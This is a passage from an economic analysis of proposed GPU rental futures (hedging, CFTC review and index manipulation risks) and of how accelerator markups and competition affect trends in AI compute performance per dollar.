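| Rent when the contracts settle | Start-up pays for chips | Gain or loss on futures | Total cost | Cost per GPU-hour |
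|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3.65 million | −$1.46 million | $5.11 million | $7 |
| $7 | $5.11 million | $0 | $5.11 million | $7 |
| $9 | $6.57 million | +$1.46 million | $5.11 million | $7 |

The start-up pays $7 an hour whether rents rise or fall, so it is protected from higher rents but can't benefit from lower ones. A cloud company could sell the same contracts to guarantee its income. Exchange fees would be negligible, as a company that isn't a member of the exchange would pay less than $7 per contract.

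The hedge works this well only if the start-up's rent matches the index. If its cloud company charges $9 but the index rises only to $8, the start-up gains $730,000 on its futures and ends up paying $8 an hour. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns about this kind of mismatch. Customers of hyperscalers would be especially exposed because Silicon Data's indices leave hyperscalers out.

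Futures also create a cash problem. Exchanges normally collect losses every day, so if the futures price fell by $1 after the purchase, the start-up would have to pay $730,000 at once. It would save the same amount on rent, but perhaps not until months later.

### The regulator's doubts

CME meant to start trading AI computing power futures on 5 October 2026. On 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, saying the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). In November CME agreed to another 60 days, which moves the review deadline to 8 January 2027. In return, it asked that no other regulated exchange be allowed to list a similar contract during the extension, as 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) reports.

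CME has competitors. On 3 September Nodal Exchange and the start-up Compute Desk announced their own cash-settled futures, based on Compute Desk's rental index for the H100's generation and Blackwell. The law firm Willkie (2026) also lists plans by the exchange company ICE, working with Ornn, and by a firm called Architect. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained that the CFTC was reviewing CME's contract at length although the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar.

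American law lets an exchange list a futures contract only if traders can't easily manipulate it. The CFTC is concerned that companies negotiate most GPU rental prices privately, and that some indices rely on prices posted by cloud companies. A company could then influence the index that determines its own trading profit.

If an index were a simple average of ten cloud companies' posted prices, one of those companies could profit by manipulating it. A company that owned 10,000 contracts and raised its own price by $5 on the day they settled would lift the index by 50 cents and gain $3.65 million. Even if all its customers left for the day, it would lose only about $336,000 on 2,000 idle chips at $7 an hour. An exchange could make this harder by limiting how many contracts one company may hold, settling on an average over a longer period, or using only completed rentals. But even completed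 rentals could be manipulated, because related companies could rent to each other to create a false impression of demand, as Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, points out.

Andrawes Bahou, who runs Compute Desk, told the CFTC that indices built from on-demand and short-term rentals were very likely to be manipulated, because those markets are small and cheap to influence. That criticism applies directly to CME's contracts. Bahou has a commercial interest in making it, since Compute Desk supplies the index for Nodal's rival product, but the concern seems reasonable given the arithmetic above.

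The CFTC received more than 100 responses to its questions about compute derivatives (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). It has not proposed rules, but its chairman, Michael Selig, has spoken enthusiastically about a market in computing. The delay therefore seems to reflect a dispute about the quality of the indices more than opposition to such a market.

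### Why the contracts cover rents and not chips

A futures contract that required the seller to deliver GPUs would face more serious problems. Nvidia could change the market price by changing its list prices, and it could decide which sellers received enough chips to deliver. Nvidia also releases a new generation every 18 to 24 months, according to Xing, so a chip named in a three-year contract would be at least one generation old on delivery.

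Defenders of the planned contracts answer that they would settle in cash based on rental prices, so nobody would have to find 1,000 B200s to deliver. Those prices come from many cloud companies' deals with customers, not from Nvidia. The CFTC also expects most computing futures to settle in cash at first, because delivery would be hard to arrange.

This reply is weaker on ageing than on delivery. As Rubin chips replace the B200, fewer people will rent B200s at on-demand prices, and the index will depend on fewer transactions. A cloud company that sells B200 futures for late 2029 will be protected against a fall in B200 rents, but by then its customers may be renting other chips. CME could add a contract for each new chip, but that would divide trading among more contracts and make each one easier to manipulate.

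Nvidia would also keep some influence over rents. It decides when to release a better chip and how many to sell, and both decisions affect what people will pay for older chips.

### What futures can and cannot change

Companies currently have to rely on estimates of what rents will be in two years. Silicon Data has published them since April 2026, based on the rates for contracts of different lengths, according to SiliconANGLE. For example, if a one-year contract costs $6 an hour and a two-year contract costs $5.50, the implied rent for the second year is about $5. A futures price would be more informative if enough people traded, because traders lose money when they are wrong.

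Futures could also make borrowing cheaper. Lenders have financed many data centres with GPUs as collateral, and they lose money if rents collapse and the borrower can't repay. Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, argues that ways of managing this risk would reduce the cost of capital (Kutler, 2026). DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the contracts, so Wilson would profit from their success.

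As a rough illustration of the benefit, suppose a cloud company borrows $40,000 for a B200 and repays it in equal yearly instalments over five years. At 12% interest, the payments come to $1.27 for every hour of the year. If the lender accepted 9% because of a hedge, they would fall to $1.17. Saving ten cents an hour would matter to a cloud company with thin margins, but it is less than 2% of the B200's rent in November 2026.

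The contracts would also end after three years, so part of a five-year loan would remain unprotected. A company whose chips arrive in a year could hedge only their first two years of use. A chip earns the most in those years, so a partial hedge may still satisfy some lenders.

Cheaper loans would encourage cloud companies to build more, but chip output would not rise while memory and wafers are in short supply. Cloud companies would have more money to bid for the same supply, which could raise the price of accelerators. TSMC or the memory makers might eventually expand in response to high futures prices, but they already receive forecasts and large advance orders, and a new factory may take longer to build than the contracts last.

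Futures also can't fix weak demand or poorly allocated capital, as Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, acknowledges. They transfer the risk of falling rents to someone willing to bear it, who then takes the loss.

The planned contracts also don't give Nvidia any new competitors. All of CME's and Nodal's contracts track rental prices for Nvidia chips, so an owner of AMD accelerators or TPUs would have no close hedge. If lenders come to prefer collateral whose value they can hedge, a cloud company might pay a lower interest rate on loans secured by Nvidia's chips than on loans secured by a rival's. Using the earlier figures, the lower rate would save about $800 a year per chip, or roughly $4,000 over five years. A rival would have to cut its price by nearly that much to offset the difference. Although the contracts are meant to turn computing into a commodity, they could therefore make it slightly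 harder for accelerators to become one.

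## What commodity pricing would do to performance per dollar

If accelerators became commodities, a dollar would buy more computing. The faster performance per dollar is already improving, the less this would matter for a forecast, because progress would soon deliver the same gain without any change in the market.

### How fast performance per dollar has been rising

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. It measures performance in bit-operations, which are a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, to make chips that use different number formats easier to compare.

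Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced the H100. The fitted rate of 49% a year could be as low as 36% or as high as 66%, and comparing the first quarter with the last gives about 40%. Three years is a short period for a trend that depends on when new chips arrive, but a longer comparison gives some support for 49%. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016, and that is also a rise of about 49% a year.

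Other estimates are lower. An earlier study by Epoch AI used the prices of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered chips commonly used by AI researchers. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) tracked the leading data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI calculated the price of each of these GPUs by dividing the launch price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the price includes equipment that may not improve as fast as the chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs alone.

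| Estimate | Chips and arithmetic counted | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 24 accelerators sold in 2023–2025, bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 report | Chips used in AI research, 32-bit | 39% | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | All GPUs in the study, 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 |
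| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre GPUs with their servers | About 30% | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | Best value in each month, 32-bit | 26% | 2.9 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat Nvidia's Tensor Cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues count them from the moment they appear, and find that peak 16-bit speed rose by 62% a year. Epoch AI treats them as a separate improvement and gets 36%. In the study of Nvidia's chips, performance per dollar grew more slowly than speed because launch prices rose by 14.8% a year over the same two decades. Inflation explains little of the disagreement, since Epoch AI's 49% would be 45% without adjusting for it.

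Very short number formats now cause a similar problem. Halving the number of bits normally doubles a chip's speed, but the B300 does about 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. Its score in bit-operations is about 55% higher with 4-bit arithmetic than with 8-bit. Epoch AI's figure for the GB300 seems to use the higher score, so some of the growth in 2025 helps only those who can work with 4-bit numbers.

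Memory has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that a dollar spent on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs bought only 9.0% more memory each year, and 7.8% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The 49% figure is far too optimistic for AI software that spends most of its time waiting for data.

### Why the cheapest chips barely register Nvidia's margin

The slowest trend in the table follows the GPU that offered the most computing per dollar each month, which is often a gaming card. In Epoch AI's 2023 report, the best value for 32-bit arithmetic was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, and on the curve Foyle discussed it was the RX 7600.

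Nvidia's margin on accelerators hardly affects a curve like this. Even an H100 sold at Foyle's figure for its manufacturing cost would offer only about a quarter of the RX 7600's 32-bit performance per dollar, so the top of the curve would not move. If AMD gave up its profit on gaming cards by cutting prices 16%, performance per dollar would rise by 19%, or about nine months of progress at 26% a year.

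A trend weighted by spending is much more sensitive to Nvidia's prices. The H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 made up 80% of the spending in Epoch AI's series in the last quarter of 2025. If Nvidia had charged 2.7 times less for them and sold the same number, while other companies kept their prices, average performance per dollar for that quarter would have doubled. The increase would have been smaller than 2.7-fold because the other 20% of spending would have bought no more than before.

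### Separating cost from markup

A chip's price is its unit cost multiplied by a markup. If a chip costs $10,000 and sells for $27,000, the markup is 2.7. Performance per dollar can therefore rise because engineers get more performance from each dollar of cost, or because the seller accepts a lower markup:

performance per dollar = (performance ÷ unit cost) ÷ markup

For small changes, growth in performance per dollar equals growth in performance per unit of cost minus growth in the markup. For large changes, one has to divide the growth factors. If performance per unit of cost rises by 49% in a year and the markup rises by 10%, performance per dollar grows by 35%, because 1.49 ÷ 1.10 = 1.35. If the markup instead falls by 10%, performance per dollar grows by 66%.

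Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Blackwell's peak at approximately 5,000 TFLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic, about 2.5 times the H100's. At the midpoints of the price ranges given earlier, an H100 cost $27,500 and a Blackwell B200 cost $35,000, so performance per dollar about doubled. But the estimated production cost nearly doubled too, so performance per dollar of production cost rose by only about 30%, and the rest of the gain came from a lower markup.

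Nvidia's accounts, which also cover networking and complete systems, suggest a steadier markup, at about four times direct cost in both early 2024 and late 2026. But if the chip-level estimates are roughly right, a falling markup has already produced some of the recent growth, and the underlying trend is slower than 49%.

Nvidia's markup probably rose in the previous generation, with the H100. In Epoch AI's series for 2023, the H100 delivered 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, although its peak speed was about three times as high, so its price must have been around two and a half times the A100's. Production cost probably rose by much less than that, because the two chips have processors of similar size and up to 80 GB of memory each. Nvidia appears to have kept most of the benefit of the H100's improvements and passed more of Blackwell's on to buyers.

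Unit cost can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. If memory prices doubled, as in the earlier example, and Nvidia kept the same markup, the price of a B200 would rise by more than half. That would erase 1.1 years of improvement in performance per dollar at 49% a year, although the chip's performance would not change.

### What a one-time fall in price is worth

A markup can't keep falling forever, because a company that never covers its costs eventually closes. Cutting it lowers the price once, without affecting how fast the price changes afterward. To convert that price fall into years of ordinary progress, we can divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, a 2.7-fold price fall equals ln 2.7 ÷ ln 1.49, or 2.5 years of progress.

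| Price falls by a factor of | Years of progress at 49% | Years at 41% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

The 2.7-fold fall is the earlier estimate of how far Nvidia could cut its prices and still break even. If the 49% trend continued, even Foyle's tenfold fall would bring the performance per dollar of the early 2030s forward by less than six years.

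The same price cut would be worth much more to someone whose software is limited by memory bandwidth. At 7.8% a year, growth by a factor of 2.7 takes 13 years.

If the markup fell gradually, the one-time gain would look like faster technical progress. A 2.7-fold fall in price spread over five years adds 22% a year to performance per dollar. Combined with 49% growth, this gives about 82% a year, after which growth would return to 49%. Someone who extended the 82% trend for another five years would count the same price cut twice and overestimate performance per dollar by a factor of 2.7.

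### Competition with and without spare capacity

Prices would fall the full 2.7-fold only if factories had enough capacity for competitors to undercut one another. A glut might push prices even lower for a while, as happens in DRAM, but performance per dollar would fall back when prices recovered.

The gain could also be much smaller. If five companies each paid for their own research, the 1.5-fold fall in price estimated earlier would equal only one year of progress in performance per dollar.

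If competition arrived while memory and packaging were still short, prices might rise by the 11–31% needed to eliminate excess demand, because competing companies would have no reason to charge less. Performance per dollar would then fall by 10–24%, setting it back three to eight months.

When new factories opened later, the price would fall by a factor of 3.5, from 31% above Nvidia's present price to 2.7 times below it. If that took three years, performance per dollar would grow by about 127% a year, but part of that growth would only reverse the earlier price increase.

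Nvidia's own price increases could cause a smaller swing of this kind. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so it doesn't include the price rise of more than 15% that server makers have announced for many systems from early 2027. A 15% rise would cancel about four months of progress at 49% a year.

### If lower profits slow research

Lower prices could also slow progress. If annual growth in performance per dollar dropped from 49% to 40% after a 2.7-fold price fall, the gain from the lower price would shrink each year and disappear after about 16 years. A buyer with the same budget every year would still have bought more computing in total than without the price fall until about year 19.

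| Growth after the price fall | Years until a 2.7-fold gain is gone | Years until a fivefold gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 | 26 |
| 30% | 7 | 12 |
| 20% | 5 | 7 |
| No growth | 2.5 | 4 |

After the 2.7-fold fall in price, Nvidia could still cover its current research spending, so research would not have to slow. A fivefold fall would be riskier because it would leave almost nothing for designing the next chip.

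Evidence on this question comes from processors for personal computers, where Intel's main rival was AMD. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) modeled how the companies choose prices and research spending while customers decide when to replace their computers. They found that without AMD, product quality would have improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year.

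The 4.2% is a proportion of the rate of progress. As a rough guide, cutting a 49% rate by that proportion leaves about 47%, and the slower progress would take more than 60 years to cancel out a 2.7-fold gain. By that standard, a drop to 40% is pessimistic.

A monopolist that sells processors may keep innovating because processors last for years. Customers who already own a good one will buy another only if it is better or cheaper, so the monopolist must compete with its own old products. Nvidia is in a similar position, although its customers currently want additional chips as well as replacements. According to Goettler, competition increases innovation if the market is growing fast, or if customers care a lot about quality and little about price. The AI chip market is growing fast, so competition might speed up progress.

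But the study compares a monopoly with two companies selling different processors. It doesn't show what would happen if many companies sold identical chips. In that market, a company that improved its design might not be able to charge more for long, since its competitors would copy the improvement.

### A check against Google's and Amazon's chips

Google and Amazon already get accelerators without paying Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI prices their chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in the last quarter of 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 about 1.9 times as much. These ratios are close to the 2.7-fold fall and far below Foyle's tenfold fall.

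The comparison overstates both chips' performance per dollar because the procurement cost leaves out what Google and Amazon spend on their own chip designers and software. Outside customers also can't get the chips at that cost. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that renting a TPU v6e on demand cost $2.70 an hour.

Google gives the v6e's peak speed as 918 TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI's figures imply a procurement cost of around $4,100. Renting one for a year at $2.70 an hour costs almost $24,000. The rent also covers servers, networking, electricity and idle time, but these can hardly explain the whole difference. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis's composite rent for an H100, whose peak speed is 8% higher, was $2.80 an hour. Hourly renters therefore paid almost the same for a given amount of peak arithmetic on either chip, although Epoch AI rates the v6e nearly six times as good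 value.

In Google's own benchmarks, the v6e delivers about four times the H100's performance per dollar on language models. Measuring real work is better than comparing peak speeds, but the result depends on which H100 price Google used. Hyperscalers charge much more for an H100 than small cloud companies do.

For chips available only for rent, Epoch AI's 2023 report instead assumed that 40% of the cloud price was profit and that the rest paid for the chip over two years. That method gives the v6e a price of about $28,000, seven times its procurement cost. The same chip can therefore raise or lower the measured trend depending on how the analyst prices it.

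Counting only arithmetic per dollar also biases the comparison toward the v6e, which has 32 GB of memory, compared with 288 GB on the B300.

One bias works the other way, because the procurement cost of a TPU still includes a large profit for Broadcom, which helps Google turn its designs into finished chips. Epoch AI adds Broadcom's margin to its estimate of production cost, and puts that margin at 55–70% for fiscal 2023. Google was therefore paying 2.2 to 3.3 times Broadcom's direct cost. Nvidia charges roughly 5 to 6 times production cost for a B200. If Broadcom's margin has stayed about the same, the difference in markups could account for most of the gap between the GB300 and the v6e.

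Google's advantage is smaller when measured by the total cost of owning and running the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Google claims that its newer TPU, Ironwood, costs it 44% less per chip to own and run than a GB200 server. Ironwood's peak speed is slightly lower than Blackwell's, so Google gets about 1.65 times as much peak performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis estimates that TPUs sustain a higher share of their peak speed than GPUs when running the most common type of AI model, which would raise the advantage to about 2 times.

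Competition can also raise average performance per dollar without changing any price. If buyers had moved $10 billion of spending from the GB300 to the v6e at Google's cost in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's average would have been 25% higher. But Google would have needed enough memory and packaging to make the extra chips.

### What happened to Intel's prices

Intel's history shows how easily people can mistake a change in markup for a change in technology. One can split the price of Intel's processors into cost and markup by combining its accounts with the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) in the processors it sold. The same method works for the memory maker Micron.

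| Average change per year | Price per transistor | Markup | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1988–1994 | −30% | +3% | −32% |
| Intel, 1994–2001 | −38% | −5% | −35% |
| Intel, 2001–2004 | −17% | +11% | −26% |
| Micron, 1990–1995 | −14% | +15% | −25% |
| Micron, 1995–2001 | −53% | −15% | −45% |
| Micron, 2001–2004 | −17% | +11% | −25% |

After 2001, the price of a transistor in an Intel processor fell less than half as fast as before. The biggest cause was that Intel's markup recovered after collapsing in the 2001 slump. But if the later period starts in 2000, before the slump, the markup matters much less and slower cost reductions become the main cause.

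The mix of products and the number of chips sold also affect the average cost, so even its slower fall doesn't prove that technology had slowed. Intel's figures for its leading processors show the production cost of a transistor falling by a steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005.

Intel's markup was only about 10% higher in 2004 than in 1988, while its cost per transistor had fallen by a factor of nearly 500. Changes in the markup strongly affected the price trend over three or four years but hardly affected it over the full sixteen. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series covers only three years, so changes in markups could strongly affect its trend.

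Intel's published prices later became misleading in another way. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that within a year of launch, Intel had cut the list price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. The official American price index followed the price of each existing processor, so it recorded almost no progress when those prices stayed flat, even though new processors offered much more for the money.

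To correct for this, Byrne and colleagues used a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for performance and compares what the same performance costs in different years. They measured performance with standard tests of real computing tasks and used only prices from a processor's first year on sale. Between 2009 and 2013, their index fell 42% a year, while the official one fell 6%. By their index, performance per dollar grew about 72% a year, compared with 6% by the official one.

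Their answer depends on how they measure quality. When Byrne and colleagues used technical features, such as clock speed and the number of processor cores, instead of test results, the index fell by only 14% a year. Clock speeds had stopped rising because faster chips overheated, but Intel was still improving performance in other ways.

Nobody outside Intel knows why its list prices stopped falling. Intel may have decided to earn more from old processors, or it may have given large customers discounts that didn't appear in the list. Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

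Nvidia's prices have some of the same problems. Epoch AI assumes that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, the chip's performance per dollar improved by about 8% a year, so nearly all of the 49% annual growth comes from customers buying newer chips. Epoch AI uses a single price throughout for those newer chips, so it can't capture later discounts. If Nvidia's hidden discounts grew from nothing to 30% over three years, performance per dollar would have grown by about 68% a year. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI saved about 30%, but there is little reason to think most customers did.

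### The trend for people who rent

People who rent chips have seen a very different trend. As H100 rents fell from about $4.70 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, the computing a dollar could rent grew by about 46% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure for purchases. But rents rebounded to $3.08 by late November 2026, which lowers the average growth since early 2023 to about 12% a year. These rates are rough because the underlying contracts differ.

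At $7.21 an hour, the newer B200 gives only about 8% more peak 8-bit arithmetic per dollar of rent than an H100 at $3.08. From the H100 of early 2023 to the B200 of November 2026, arithmetic per dollar grew 14% a year. If the B200 had rented for $3.91, as the forward curve predicted a year earlier, the growth rate would have been 34%.

In 2026, renters were paying more for old chips, but buyers who could get new ones did much better. According to Nishball and colleagues' figures, performance per dollar of purchase price roughly doubled between the GB300 and Rubin systems.

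A price cut by Nvidia would widen this gap if the number of chips stayed the same. Cloud companies would pay less for their chips but have no more of them to offer, so they could charge the same rent. The usual measure of performance per dollar would rise by a factor of 2.7, but renters would get no more performance for their money.

If chips were plentiful, cloud companies would have to compete by passing on the saving, but renters would still gain less than buyers. Part of the cost of a data centre goes to companies other than Nvidia, so cutting Nvidia's prices by a factor of 2.7 would only halve the cost of a gigawatt of capacity built with Rubin, from $50 billion to about $25 billion. With that cost spread over five years and electricity added, the annual cost per megawatt would fall from $10.7 million to $5.7 million, a factor of 1.9.

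Ending the shortage would do more for customers on short contracts. If the rent on CoreWeave's three-to-six-month contracts fell from about $40 million to $10.7 million per megawatt a year, with Nvidia's prices unchanged, these customers would get 3.7 times as much computing for their money.
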